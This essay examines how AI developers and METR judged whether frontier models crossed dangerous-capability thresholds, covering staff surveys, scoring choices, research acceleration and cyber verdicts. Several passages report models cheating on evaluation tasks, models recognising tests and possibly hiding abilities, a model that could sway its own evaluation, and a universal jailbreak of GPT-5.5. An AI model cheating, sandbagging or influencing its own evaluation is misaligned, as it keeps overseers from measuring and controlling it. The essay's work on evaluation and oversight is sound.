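Anthropic had built a set of machine learning tasks on which a low score would show that a model was below the threshold. Opus 4.6 passed most of them, so the company planned to stop using them. On a second set, based partly on scaled-down versions of projects by Anthropic researchers, the model scored 0.613. The designer of that set had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. A score 0.013 above that mark no longer rules out equivalence, but it doesn't show that the model can do a researcher's job.

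Some results also depended heavily on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work. One task was to make low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speed-up would take an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. The model's best result was 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just short of the 8-hour threshold, and 427-fold with an experimental one, above the 40-hour threshold.

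Anthropic described this as a "gray zone" in which the model's distance from the threshold was unclear. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to meet a security standard that it already applied and make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing dangerous goals. It prepared a report to serve as that written case. The verdict therefore made little difference to the safeguards on Opus 4.6, but it affected what outsiders could conclude about the model.

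### The staff survey

Anthropic asked the 16 staff whether better scaffolding and tools could, "with over 50% probability", turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already replace such a researcher.

Anthropic then went back to the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. When questioned further, each either revealed that they had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic. Anthropic reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

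The inconsistencies were a good reason to ask again, but Anthropic describes going back only to the five. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, and rechecking only the five can lower the count but not raise it. Suppose 4 of 16 people really think the model could replace a researcher, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people will then say "yes", three of them by mistake. Questioning only those six again would reduce the count to three, while questioning all 16 would give the correct count of four. Staff may also find it hard to defend an unusual answer when their employer asks them to explain it.

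The follow-up greatly changed the apparent result. With 5 "yes" answers out of 16, a standard 95% interval for the share of similar staff who would say "yes" is 11% to 59%. With no "yes" answers, it is 0% to 21%.

Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of its models, whose work might be unusually easy to automate, so this time it included people from general research and maintenance roles. However, people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. The 16 people surveyed estimated that the model raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

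The respondents' reasons may be more informative than the count. They said that Opus 4.6 could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself, did not understand the organisation's priorities and struggled to revise its plans. Any of these weaknesses could prevent it from replacing a researcher. But several respondents thought the model already had enough "raw power" and mainly lacked context and tools. It sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day with some human help. Better scaffolding might close gaps in context and tools, so they are a weaker basis for a verdict of "below".

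### Why a question about 50% is not enough

Someone who answers "no" to Anthropic's question is saying only that the probability is 50% or less. In the numerical example, a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the decision-maker should act cautiously at any probability above 4.8%. The table shows three imaginary panels whose members all agree with one another.

| Probability that every member gives | "Yes" answers out of 16 | Expected cost of the ordinary action | Expected cost of the cautious action |
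|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 45% | 0 | 9.00 | 0.55 |

All three panels give the same survey result, but only the first supports the ordinary action. Asking more people wouldn't help, because 1,600 people who each put the probability at 20% would still give no "yes" answers. The share of "yes" answers isn't a probability either, so five out of 16 doesn't mean that the model has a 31% chance of being above the threshold.

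A question about 50% would suit a decision where the two errors are equally bad. Anthropic used an even higher standard to interpret the survey. It had not fixed a number beforehand, but it expected a model above the threshold to receive many "yes" answers across most or all of its research areas. This in effect required showing that the model had crossed the threshold, although the company's policy at the time required showing that it was well below.

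The company could instead ask whether the probability is above 5%, or offer ranges such as under 1%, 1–5%, 5–20%, 20–50% and over 50%. People who disagree about the consequences could then apply their own cut-offs to the same answers. But the answers might still be inaccurate, since respondents may not be able to tell a 2% chance from an 8% one.

### METR's review

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to support the broader conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was "very low", because Anthropic's models could not yet do the work. METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI models, reviewed this argument with access to some unpublished material. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

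METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. A further objection was that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. A model might let each researcher do the work of several even if it couldn't replace any of them.

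METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. This evidence makes Anthropic's verdict more likely to be correct, but Anthropic did not have it when it released the model.

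METR recommended reframing the questions, surveying more people and offering finer answer options. It also asked Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress. Finer options would address the problem with the 50% question. A larger sample would reduce the effect of chance, but not any error the staff share.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has adopted the changes to its surveys. Later in February 2026, it dropped the threshold the question was about. The staff figures METR published in November 2026 came from informal Slack polls and interviews about productivity, so they don't show whether Anthropic adopted the changes.

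### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR had doubts about the survey partly because it had found in earlier research that calibrated answers to similar questions were difficult to get. In a trial it ran in 2025, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, so their estimate after the trial overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80).

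If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they overrated Opus 4.6, which would make a verdict of "below" safer. But the trial involved other people, older models and a different question, so we can't use it to correct the survey. It shows that experts can be wrong about whether AI helps or hinders them, even on work they have just finished. Predicting whether a model could replace a colleague within three months is probably harder.

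Trials like this one have also become harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. METR has therefore explored alternatives, such as automatically analysing transcripts of the agents' work.

### How one scoring choice can span a threshold

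METR also measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated.

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 25 and fails in 35.

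| How to count cheating | Success rate | Completes at least half? |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40% | No |
| Leave those attempts out | 53% | Yes |
| As success | 65% | Yes |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest estimate is less than a third of a 40-hour working week and the highest is nearly seven weeks. If a company's threshold were being able to complete week-long tasks, the model would be well below it on the lowest estimate and above it on the other two. More attempts would not resolve this, because the difference comes from a decision about what counts as success.

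Whether to count cheating as failure depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether a model can replace a researcher has reason to do so, because the model hasn't done the work. But cheating doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, so a company that wants to rule out a dangerous ability should not treat attempts that involved cheating as evidence that the ability is missing. It could close the loophole and run the tasks again, or at least report its verdict under each way of counting.

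Ordinary measurement error can span the same threshold. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein of METR called the measurement extremely noisy.

### Work that is hard to score

METR extended its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

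These results resemble the staff's complaints about Opus 4.6 nine months earlier. Tasks that a computer can mark automatically are the easiest to use for both training and testing models. Models may therefore reach the ceiling of the available tests while remaining weak at other parts of a researcher's job. Testing those parts takes human judges, which brings back the problem of expert judgement that automated tests were supposed to avoid.

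Data from OpenAI's own research also suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that real work is much messier than METR's tasks and that forecasts based on benchmarks are too high.

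The two measures assess different things, and neither is the threshold itself. A company that relied on the benchmarks might conclude too early that the threshold had been crossed, while one that waited until agents could do all kinds of work might overlook a large acceleration of research. METR raised the second concern in its objection to the February report.

### A speed-up close to the limit

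By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's main test for automated research was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this with access to internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

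This is a borderline case with published numbers. The chance that the pace has at least doubled is between about 40% and 55%, depending on the shape of the curve fitted to the interval. The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline, which Anthropic's threshold defines as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that pace was 10% faster than the one METR used, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.7. If it was 10% slower, the estimate rises to 2.1.

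The result also depends on which models the estimate includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks one could still argue, looking only at released models, that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Outsiders couldn't have resolved that disagreement because they couldn't see the internal models.

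Staff estimates provide a rough check. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This sounds far above a doubling, but faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress depends partly on computing power for training, which AI has not accelerated. The rest comes from better methods, and finding those requires experiments as well as researchers' time. If the two matter equally:

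speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. That would mean methods contribute between half and two-thirds of normal progress. The table applies these assumptions to the staff's estimates.

| Speed-up in researchers' work | Speed-up in methods | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
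| 2 times (median estimate for Opus 4.6) | 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 to 2.2 times |
| 12 times (average in the later polls) | 3.5 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

The first row suggests that Opus 4.6 fell well short of doubling the pace of progress, if its users judged their own productivity correctly. The middle row assumes that the later users overestimated their productivity by the same factor as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, which lowers the overall pace from clearly above the threshold to about level with it. Cotra also points out that new ideas become harder to find as research speeds up, so sustaining a faster pace takes a growing boost from AI. This would lower the last column further.

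People drew different conclusions from the evidence, partly because they disagreed about whether expected progress was already certain enough to count. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself and had not seen the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. According to Zinner, Anthropic had said by 10 November that it met the threshold on the basis of expected models.

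### GPT-6 Astra and cyber attack

OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra went from uncertain to definite within weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber attack, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stricter security rules. In September, it declared that Astra had reached that level and restricted access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

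Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The August pause was provisional, and the September verdict resolved the doubt. Anthropic also applied provisional safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but never published a verdict on that model.

Cyber capability is probably easier to confirm than the other capabilities, because evaluators can let a model attempt something close to the dangerous task itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 on a simulated company network. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the model could complete a 32-step attack that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. A complete attack is stronger evidence than success at separate steps,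 although a simulated network may be easier to break into than a real one with people defending it. Nobody can safely test a biological weapon in the same way, and testing whether a model can replace a researcher could take months. But a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, so OpenAI could more easily confirm that a model has crossed the threshold than rule it out.

OpenAI again gave definite verdicts in November, for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, in which OpenAI judged that both models met the "Critical" level for cyber attack and the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons. It also judged that Astra, but not Sol, met the "High" level for AI self-improvement. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released outside the company. The 2025 framework defined "High" for AI self-improvement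 as a benefit equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model can meet that definition while failing at many research tasks.

The new Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability but can't fake a successful attack, so this casts more doubt on verdicts that a model is below a level than on verdicts that it is above one. Mowshowitz doubted that the models had reached the "Critical" level for biology but was not confident. He would have been more worried if they had not already reached it for cyber attack.

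### Who decided and who could check

In each of these cases, the developer decided whether its own model had crossed the threshold. For Opus 4.6, one Anthropic team wrote up the evidence on automated research and another criticised it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy then made the decision. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to repair its testing software and analyse results under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a model with dangerous goals could influence its own evaluation in this way, but found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had such goals.

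Outside reviewers could examine some of these verdicts, but only after the developer had acted. METR later also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August report, as part of an investigation with much wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In both reviews METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the danger, but it questioned the evidence in the first and where the models stood relative to the threshold in the second.

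Outsiders can do little to check METR's work. Anthropic was allowed to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration. METR was still allowed to publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to accelerate too. That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, and a second reviewer with the same access could reduce the dependence on METR while keeping the details secret.

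A verdict of "below" needs outside checking more than a verdict of "above", because the developer usually benefits from fewer restrictions. But a developer can also gain from calling its product dangerous. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was referring to a competitor when he described frightening people about a model as "incredible marketing".

Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous, its safeguards also need checking. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer argues that developers should not make the final decision about release. A government body making that decision would need access to the final version and enough time to test it, and would still have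 to choose a cut-off for models whose test results were inconclusive.
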